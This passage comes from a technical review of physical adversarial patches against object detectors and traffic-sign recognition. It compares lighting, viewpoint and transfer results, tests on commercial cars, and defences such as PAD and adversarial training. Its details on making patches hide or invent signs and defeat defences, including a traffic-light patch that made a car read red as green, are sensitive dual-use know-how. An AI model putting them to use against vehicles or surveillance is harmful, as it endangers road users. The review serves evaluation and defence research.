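The lighting therefore varied as it does on real streets, but the researchers inferred it from the pictures rather than measuring it. To check the method, they photographed 44 pairs of signs with and without a printed patch, in four scenes. The typical error in the pasted patch's colours was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as large as the biggest brightness shift in the usual augmentation. So even a fitted change of contrast and brightness misses much of what happens to a printed patch.

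For comparison, the same attacks were run on clean drawings of signs pasted onto street scenes. The small patch was a 25 cm square, and the large one was two 25 by 51 cm rectangles. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for three ordinary detectors. YOLOF is a one-stage detector, and DINO is a transformer detector.

| Detector | Small patch, drawn signs | Small patch, real signs | Large patch, drawn signs | Large patch, real signs |
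|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |

Tests on drawn signs overstated the small patch's success by 29 to 50 percentage points. Lighting accounts for a substantial part of such errors. When Hingun and colleagues left out the lighting adjustment, the attack success rate rose by 23 points with YOLOF and by 14 with Faster R-CNN. Replacing the perspective adjustment with simpler ones had a much smaller effect.

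The researchers also tried adding photometric augmentation to the optimisation, using either random colour changes or uniform noise, at three strengths each. In this test, which used 100 types of sign, Faster R-CNN missed or mislabelled 15.4% of the signs when the patches had been made without augmentation, and between 15.4% and 16.1% when they had been made with it. Augmentation also made little difference against two detectors that the researchers had trained to resist patches.

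Lighting reduced the attack's success, and training the patch with random colour changes did not restore it. These results could both be explained if dull light mainly reduces contrast, because an optimiser that already uses strong colours can't add more. The patches were also optimised using the real lighting of five signs of each type, so random changes may have added little. Although the patches were digital, this is still the best comparison of patches with and without photometric augmentation under realistic light.

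The attack in that comparison was weak. Faster R-CNN failed on 4.3% of the signs without any patch, and the patches raised that by only 11 percentage points. Augmentation might matter more for a stronger attack, or for an attacker who can't optimise the patch on pictures with realistic lighting.

Pavlitska and colleagues ran one of the few road tests that compare printed patches in different weather. They placed a patch below a traffic light to try to make a research car classify red as green. Under a bright, clear sky, the patch lowered the model's confidence only slightly and never changed the label. Under an overcast sky, it sometimes changed the label.

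Pavlitska and colleagues optimised their patches over an unusually wide range of brightness changes, but the patches still did not work in the sun. A printed patch also failed in the brightest light in the indoor test by Schack and colleagues. However, Pavlitska and colleagues noted the weather without measuring the light, and they give no success rates. The sky also changes how the lamp looks to the camera, so the patch may not be responsible for the whole difference. The aerial trials over the side street showed no large difference between sun and shade.

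### When the camera moves

Road signs face oncoming traffic, which may be why perspective mattered little in *REAP*. *AdvScene* varies the camera position much more. It reconstructs a real place in 3D from photographs, attaches a patch to an object in the reconstruction and renders the scene from thousands of positions. It scores each patch by the range of positions from which the patch works, instead of by one favourable view.

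The method was tested in seven places with printed patches on objects such as a stop sign, a laptop and a book, using about 305 photographs per place. The target was a classifier, so the results may not carry over to detectors. The table compares the attack success rate (ASR) of the printed patches with two predictions for the same camera positions, one from the reconstruction and one from the common method of warping a flat patch and pasting it into the picture.

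| Distance and angle | Printed patch | Flat patch, pasted | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m, over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1 to 3 m, over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m, under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| All photographs | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

The researchers describe the overall match between the reconstruction and the prints as 99.3%, because the two averages differ by 0.7 points. This overstates the match, since overestimates at some distances cancel underestimates at others. Across all eight combinations of distance and angle in the study, the reconstruction was wrong by 6 points on average and the pasted patch by 19. The reconstruction is clearly better, but beyond 3 metres, where many real cameras would be, it overestimated the patches by 15 to 17 points.

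At angles beyond 45 degrees, the printed patches almost never worked from under a metre but worked in two thirds of the photographs from 1 to 3 metres, so the results also don't support a simple rule about angle. The groups of photographs may differ in their mix of objects and places, which would explain part of the apparent effect of angle.

The researchers then used reconstructions of other scenes to compare parts of EOT, again with classifiers. Geometric changes alone gave most of the benefit. Patches optimised with only blur, noise and compression failed from nearly every position, as did patches optimised with only reduced resolution and coarser pixel values. Patches optimised with all the changes worked over a wider range of distances than those optimised with geometric changes alone.

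This is evidence that noise can't replace geometric augmentation, but it doesn't settle whether brightness and contrast changes help. The researchers did not vary the light in the reconstructed scenes, which they name as a limitation. The tests therefore could not show whether a patch prepared for different lighting performs better when the light changes.

One study tested detectors in 28 driving scenes, with patches on roadside signs. The patches quickly lost their effect as the view moved away from the one used for optimisation, and the pattern of loss differed between YOLOv8 and RT-DETR. However, each patch was optimised from a single view of one scene. A patch optimised over many photographs, as Thys and colleagues' patches were, might work from more positions.

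### Unfamiliar detectors

The full-distance patch made for YOLOv5 succeeded in 74% of pictures with that detector, but in only 26% to 63% with six others. Random patterns succeeded in 4% to 19% of pictures with the same six. Switching to a different detector could therefore reduce the patch's success rate by more than half, even in the same light.

Optimising on more than one detector recovered most of this loss. Cheng, Hu and colleagues optimised another patch on two versions of Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector that also outlines each object. It reached 75% to 87% on five detectors that were not used to optimise it. All of these were published research models, which may resemble one another more than they resemble commercial detection software.

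Attacks were far less successful in a test of commercial cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 that display the road signs they recognise. They recreated three published attacks that hide signs, optimised each on both YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and applied them to stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. Not every car recognises both signs, so this gave 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. They tested each combination in three drives.

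In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car recognised the sign every time. In the other two, it missed the sign on all three drives. Both successful attacks were on the stop sign and involved the same car model, which still recognised the speed limit sign under every attack. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average of 51.6% on unfamiliar research models.

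Wang and colleagues ran the only field study here that used a light meter. They drove on sunny afternoons and only in light between 25,000 and 30,000 lux, a range of about a quarter of a stop. Differences in light therefore can't explain why one car failed and the others didn't, but the study didn't cover shade or dusk. With three drives per combination, the failure could also be due to chance. A patch that worked 60% of the time would fail on all three drives about 6% of the time.

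Earlier reports of success on commercial cars each involved a single car model. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. Wang and colleagues recreated three attacks, one of which had fooled a commercial car in its original test. That attack failed on all four cars they tested. Some cars are evidently vulnerable to some patches, but success on one car is weak evidence that a patch will work on another.

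### The rest of the system

Most patch studies score each image separately, whereas a car combines many images before it acts. Wang and colleagues also tested whether cars store the signs they detect. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four car models still responded as though the sign were there. Ordinary tracking software typically discards an object within about three seconds.

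This memory makes signs harder to hide and easier to invent. Suppose a car has 30 independent chances to recognise a sign, and a patch hides the sign with a probability of 95% each time. The patch must succeed on every occasion, which happens with a probability of

0.95^30 = 21%

If a different patch makes the car see a false sign with a probability of only 5% each time, one success is enough. Its probability of succeeding at least once is

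1 − 0.95^30 = 79%

Successive pictures resemble one another, so the chances for each picture aren't independent in practice, and the true gap is smaller. Still, when Wang and colleagues rescored earlier attacks to account for memory, some success rates of about 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even though the attacker knew the detector's parameters.

The simpler explanation for the failed attacks on the four cars is that the patches did not transfer to the cars' detectors. Memory probably isn't the main reason, because all six attacks also failed on the one car without it, and the only car they fooled had it. For cars with memory, the slow test speed may have made the attack harder. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign at 5 mph, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, so at the slower speed it has roughly five times as many chances to recognise the sign.

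The traffic-light attack by Pavlitska and colleagues faced other obstacles in their research car, which ran a detector on two camera streams and checked the results against a detailed map and earlier images. The car used the map to reject false traffic lights. If a patch hid a real light, the car treated that light's state as unknown. Where two lights applied to the same lane, attacking one did not change the decision, because the car relied on the other.

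The car's extra checks prevented some errors, but with only one traffic light, the attack could still become dangerous. On some approaches, the car mistook a red light for green and kept its speed. Closer to the light, it sometimes switched between reading red and green, so it alternated between braking hard and driving on. Within 2 metres it always recognised the red light again, but too late to stop before the stop line.

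It is unclear how often the wrong readings occurred. Pavlitska and colleagues call them inconsistent in one passage and reliable at medium distances in another. They also give the test distances as 1 to 7 metres but describe the attack as weaker below 7 metres.

### Newer attacks and public demonstrations

Two papers from April 2026 report strong attacks in the physical world, but their tests are weak evidence of how patches perform in the field. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, volunteers wore printed patches in offices, corridors and places with busy backgrounds. The researchers also ran 20 trials at each combination of three distances and three angles. They report high success rates, particularly at 1 to 1.5 metres.

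The researchers describe 1.5 metres as far range for surveillance, although many surveillance cameras film people from much further away. In *DePatch*'s printed test, the older patch failed completely at 4.5 metres, so success at 1.5 metres is a poor guide to longer distances. The light was uncontrolled, and the researchers did not compare patches made with and without photometric augmentation.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* offers less physical evidence. It shows example photographs of vehicles and people with printed patches, indoors and outdoors, and describes the success rates as consistently high without reporting them. The lighting was again uncontrolled. The paper also gives only example pictures from its tests in a driving simulator.

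The digital tests in this paper include useful controls. On a standard set of photographs, the three target detectors had an average mAP of 50.5% with a plain white patch, 54.2% with a grey one and 56.3% with random noise. The new patch lowered it to 28.3%, and the patch by Thys and colleagues lowered it to 32.1%. Most of the drop therefore came from using an optimised pattern, and relatively little from the new method.

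The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time, though not the colour changes. Without the smoothness term, the patch became much weaker against Faster R-CNN, whose mAP rose from 29.3% to 37.8%. Blanking out a random square of the patch during optimisation changed mAP by about one point or less on each detector. Similar methods helped much more in *DePatch* and in the work of Huang and colleagues, so the value of erasing parts of a patch seems to depend on the rest of the optimisation.

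Public demonstrations of adversarial patterns in 2026 included a car wrap aimed at the roadside cameras of Flock, an American maker of number-plate readers, and a shirt by the German artist Simon Weckert. Such demonstrations can draw attention to a possible weakness, but they can't establish how often a pattern works. That would require a known detector and camera, counts of frames with the pattern and with an ordinary print, and a record of the distance and light.

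## Do defences hold when the light changes?

Most of the patches described so far were tested on detectors with no defence. The operator of a camera system can alter every picture before it reaches the detector, find the patch and cover it, or train the detector on pictures that contain patches. A change of light can affect any of these defences as well as the patch. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) argues that defences often handle patches and natural noise separately, and that this leaves them weak against unfamiliar forms of either.

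### Altering the picture

JPEG compression is a common defence of this kind. It splits the picture into small blocks and describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns. It then divides the strength F of each pattern by a step size Q and rounds the result:

stored value = round(F / Q)

Fine patterns usually get larger steps than coarse ones. Dividing a fine pattern's strength of 14 by a step of 40 gives 0.35, which rounds to zero, so the pattern disappears. Dividing a coarse pattern's strength of 300 by a step of 10 gives exactly 30, so the pattern is preserved.

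Compression can therefore erase an attack made of fine noise. It does much less to a patch designed for printing, because the smoothness term in the optimisation has already removed most of the fine detail. Blurring has the same limitation. Averaging three neighbouring pixels with values of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2 halves the middle one to 0.4, but averaging values of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.54 leaves the middle one at 0.52.

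Random changes during optimisation further protect the patch against defences that alter the image. A defence that lowers the contrast by 10% or adds weak noise stays within the range of changes the optimiser has already sampled. A defence outside that range can still work, but stronger alterations also make ordinary objects harder to detect.

In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested JPEG compression and randomized smoothing on aerial pictures of cars, using patches optimised to be smooth and to work under random brightness, contrast and noise. JPEG compression worked well against a patch of random pixels, but the optimised patch lowered the detector's confidence about as much as it did without compression. Randomized smoothing, which adds noise to many copies of a picture and combines the detections, also failed. The noise it adds closely resembles the noise used to make the patch,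 but that may not be why it failed, because even a patch of random pixels lowered the confidence to 0.46 with smoothing. The test included no patches optimised without augmentation, so smoothness alone could explain why the optimised patches survived compression.

An attacker who knows about the defence can do even better. Local gradients smoothing (LGS) suppresses areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) optimised patches separately against a detector with LGS and one without it. AP was 24.1% with LGS and 37.3% without, so the attack was stronger against the defended detector. In the six-device test by Wei and colleagues, JPEG compression also made two of the three CAP patches more successful.

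### Finding and covering the patch

Tolerating noise and brightness changes doesn't help a patch once a defence program has painted over it in the image. But the program must first recognise the patch in whatever light the camera films it.

SAC and NAPGuard learn to recognise patches from examples. NutNet instead trains a network to reconstruct ordinary pictures and covers the areas that the network reconstructs badly. *PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) needs no training on patches and relies on two ways in which a patch should differ from its surroundings.

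One is that the surroundings reveal little about the patch's content. PAD measures this with mutual information, which for two neighbouring areas A and B is

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B)

H(A) is the uncertainty about the pixels in A, and H(A | B) is the uncertainty that remains once B is known. The other difference is image quality. A patch pasted into a photograph comes from a different file, so it usually changes by a different amount than the rest of the picture when PAD recompresses the whole picture. PAD weights the two measures equally, keeps the highest-scoring 20% of the picture, removes small scattered areas, and outlines what remains with a general segmentation model.

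Printing removes much of the difference in quality between the patch and the scene, because the same lens, sensor and compression then process both. Jing and colleagues expected this measure to be weaker for printed patches, but kept the equal weights.

### Eleven defences on the same patches

Developers usually test their defences on different patches and with different settings. Zheng, Sun and colleagues compared 11 defences under common conditions in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to make 94 patches, and pasted each into 1,000 photographs. For five of the defences, the table shows the AP for people, averaged over the detectors. The last column gives the lowest result for any combination of attack and detector.

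| Defence | No patch | With patches, average | With patches, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 30.7% | n/a |
| NutNet | 89.4% | 76.5% | 55.8% |
| PAD | 91.4% | 76.1% | 41.0% |
| NAPGuard | 92.7% | 75.9% | 46.9% |
| LGS | 86.6% | 71.6% | 29.6% |
| SAC | 92.7% | 60.9% | 20.6% |

NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard perform almost equally on average, but PAD takes about 30 seconds per picture, far too long for live video. Zheng and colleagues considered smoothing too weak against patches that are already smooth, so they used LGS only to locate the patch and then covered it, as they did with the other defences. The LGS result therefore doesn't show that smoothing works.

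NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet had the lowest attack success rate. A defence doesn't need to trace a patch exactly if it covers enough of the patch to disrupt the pattern. Patch-location accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for measuring whether the detector still finds people.

Most defences helped little against natural-looking patches, such as a picture of a dog. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the defences had learned from too narrow a range of patches. Other researchers had attributed the problem to a lack of unusual fine detail in natural-looking patches, but Zheng and colleagues found about as much fine detail in them as in the others. The natural-looking patches were also weaker, leaving AP at 71% to 73% with no defence, so there was less accuracy to recover.

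Retraining NAPGuard on the new dataset, which has more varied patches, raised its AP from 52% to 73% on one type of patch absent from the training set, and from 50% to 71% on another.

Attackers could get past many defences once they knew how those defences worked. PAD held up fairly well, partly because attackers can't get a usable gradient from its segmentation step. This makes the attack harder to optimise, but an effective patch may still exist.

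### The same defences on printed patches

For the physical test, Zheng and colleagues printed 30 of the patches and filmed them with an iPhone 16 Pro. They collected 540 frames across five light levels, distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, and angles from −90 to 90 degrees.

The attacks weakened as the light increased, and the defended detectors found more people. The attacks also weakened with distance, with AP rising from 60% to 85% over the range of distances. The defences did worst when the patch roughly faced the camera, where AP was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles.

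These results show that performance varied with light, but not that the defences themselves worked better in bright light. People may simply be easier to detect there, and the patch may be weaker. To separate these effects, a tester could calculate the share of the lost accuracy that a defence recovers:

(AP with defence − AP without defence) / (AP without a patch − AP without defence)

In a hypothetical example, AP in dim light is 80% without a patch, 40% with a patch, and 60% with both the patch and a defence. In bright light, the values are 95%, 75% and 85%. The defended detector's AP under attack is higher in bright light (85% rather than 60%), but the defence recovers half of the AP lost to the patch in both cases.

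The light levels are numbered from 1 to 5, with no lux measurements or stated exposure mode. If the phone adjusted its exposure, brighter light may have reduced noise and motion blur rather than causing clipping. The sample is also small, with 540 frames in total and 18 per patch. Five light levels and three distances make 15 combinations, so each patch has only about one frame per combination, even before accounting for changes of angle.

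Defences that did well on pasted patches generally did well on printed ones, but PAD fell behind many of the others. It still found and removed the patches, but it often misclassified people as patches and covered them too.

This may happen because PAD keeps the highest-scoring 20% of every picture, whether or not a patch stands out. A pasted patch that clearly differs in quality from its surroundings should fill much of that 20%. Once printing weakens this difference, other areas can score as highly as the patch, and the segmentation model can neatly outline a person because a person is a distinct object. Zheng and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the weights.

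PAD's original physical tests could easily have missed the problem. On the *APRICOT* photographs, PAD cut the attack success rate to 2.27%, but the patches in those photographs make a detector report objects that aren't there, so covering a real person would not count as a failure. For the other test, Jing and colleagues printed nine patches and chose 1,100 photographs in which the attacks worked relatively well, which left out many less favourable combinations of light, distance and angle.

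*AntiStyler* (2026), which presents a rival defence, also reports that PAD can remove too much. On one set of photographs without patches, PAD lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 51.6% to 39.8%. On a similar set, the mAP of the transformer detector DETR fell only from 52.8% to 50.6%. In another dataset, which has photographs of printed patches, all the defences lowered accuracy when no patch was present, and only the new method improved it when a patch was present. Its developers have an interest in this result, so an independent test would be more convincing.

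### Training the detector on patches

Adversarial training changes the detector itself. It looks for the detector weights that give the lowest value of

average over pictures of (the highest loss that an allowed attack can cause)

The program alternates between strengthening the attack and adjusting the detector to withstand it. This takes a lot of computation, because each picture needs its own attack and may contain many objects.

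PBCAT reduces computation by using the same gradient calculation to update both the attack and the detector. It places a patch at a random position on about half of the objects, divides it into 64 squares, and keeps the 32 that affect the loss most. It also adds a faint adversarial pattern to the whole picture, changing each pixel value by at most 4/255. Training Faster R-CNN took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for AdvOD, an earlier method that uses only faint changes.

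The table shows the AP for people in digital tests. The attacker knew each detector's parameters and optimised the pattern against that detector. AdvTexture and AdvCaT are patterns that cover a person's clothes.

| Training | No attack | Patch by Thys and colleagues | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| AdvOD | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

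PBCAT lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 0.8 percentage points, a small loss compared with the improvement under attack. Surprisingly, training on square patches alone gave an AP of 35.4% against the patch by Thys and colleagues, no better than ordinary training. Adding the faint pattern to the training raised AP to 72.8%, even though no printed patch looks like that pattern.

The physical evidence for PBCAT is limited. Li and colleagues ran the detector on four videos of people in adversarial clothing, indoors and outdoors. They report that it detected the people in most frames, but give no counts. They argue that digital tests are enough because printing errors and changes in lighting weaken the attack. But changes in lighting can also weaken the defence, and PAD's results show that a good digital score doesn't guarantee a good result on printed patches.

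*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides better physical evidence, though for AdvOD and not PBCAT. Printed clothes made for an undefended detector succeeded in 96% of frames against that detector, but in only 5% against one trained with AdvOD. Clothes made for the AdvOD detector succeeded against it in 77%. Adversarial training can therefore stop printed patterns made for an undefended detector and still fail against an attacker who has access to the trained one.

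The ranking of the defences also changed with printing. Against clothes designed to defeat several defences at once, Jedi, which looks for areas with unusually varied pixels, ranked first in the digital test but fifth of nine when the clothes were printed. For all four sets of printed clothes, the attack success rates with SAC and NAPGuard were exactly the same as with no defence, so these two probably didn't detect the patterns at all.

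ARMOR, by Wang, Lau and colleagues, uses a simpler kind of training. It pastes patches of random pixels onto cars and, in part of the training, blacks out the background. The table shows the detector's average confidence for cars in digital tests. All three versions also trained on simulated weather, including brighter and darker light.

| Training | No patch | Patch made for the original detector | Patch made for this detector |
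|---|---|---|---|
| Weather only | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Weather and random patches | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Full method | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Adding weather to the training raised confidence from 0.18 to 0.36 against the patch made for the original detector, but only from 0.11 to 0.14 against a patch made for the weather-trained detector. Learning to cope with varied light is evidently not enough to resist a patch. The full method did much better, although other versions of the attack reduced its confidence to as low as 0.48.

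The full method kept a confidence of 0.54 under simulated weather against a patch made for it. But the test used the same kinds of weather as the training, so it doesn't show how the detector would perform in unfamiliar light. With a printed patch on a real car, the full method's confidence was 0.75, compared with 0.38 after weather training alone. Wang, Lau and colleagues don't report measured light levels for this test, or results for a printed random pattern.

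They tested one condition that the training had left out, motion blur, by filming fast-moving toy cars. With a printed patch, the detector's confidence was 0.59 under the full method and 0.23 under weather training alone. Without a patch, it was 0.65 and 0.95 respectively. A defence can therefore lower confidence on patch-free images much more in conditions that the detector wasn't trained on. Neither PBCAT nor ARMOR has a published test on printed patches in which the light was measured and differed from the training conditions.

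### What a physical test should vary and report

A tester should measure the light in lux at the patch and report the type of lamp or the weather. The exposure mode matters just as much, and a thorough test would include both fixed and automatic exposure. Fixed exposure shows how clipping and darkness affect the pattern, while automatic exposure is closer to how most cameras operate. For automatic exposure, the report should also give the camera's exposure time and gain. Other researchers also need to know the camera model, its processing settings and the compression, since these can change the patch before the image reaches a defence.

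The number of independent sessions says more about the reliability of a result than the number of frames. Bagley and colleagues found large, irregular jumps in the strength of printed patches as the distance changed, and suggested that image processing and the surrounding light played a part. Hundreds of frames from one session could all share the same accident of lighting. A standard formula estimates how many independent frames a test is worth:

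effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the total number of frames, m is the number per session, and r is the correlation between frames from the same session. If r is 0.3, 540 frames from ten sessions give about as much information as 32 independent frames. The same number of frames from 54 sessions gives about as much as 146. Each session should involve setting up the camera, lights and print again.

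At every light level, the tester should also record frames with no pattern and frames with a random pattern of the same size and similar colours, printed in the same way. The detector should be run on all the frames with and without the defence. In the digital test by Zhang and colleagues, Faster R-CNN had an AP of 88.5% when people's clothes carried a random pattern, but adding SAC reduced it to 48.5%. This control revealed that the defence could make the detector miss people wearing harmless clothes.

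Evaluations should report results separately for each light level, distance and camera, much as *AdvScene* separates them by distance and angle. A patch that works in 95% of frames in the shade and 5% in the sun has the same average as one that works in 50% of frames in both, but it poses a greater risk to a camera that always faces a shaded doorway.
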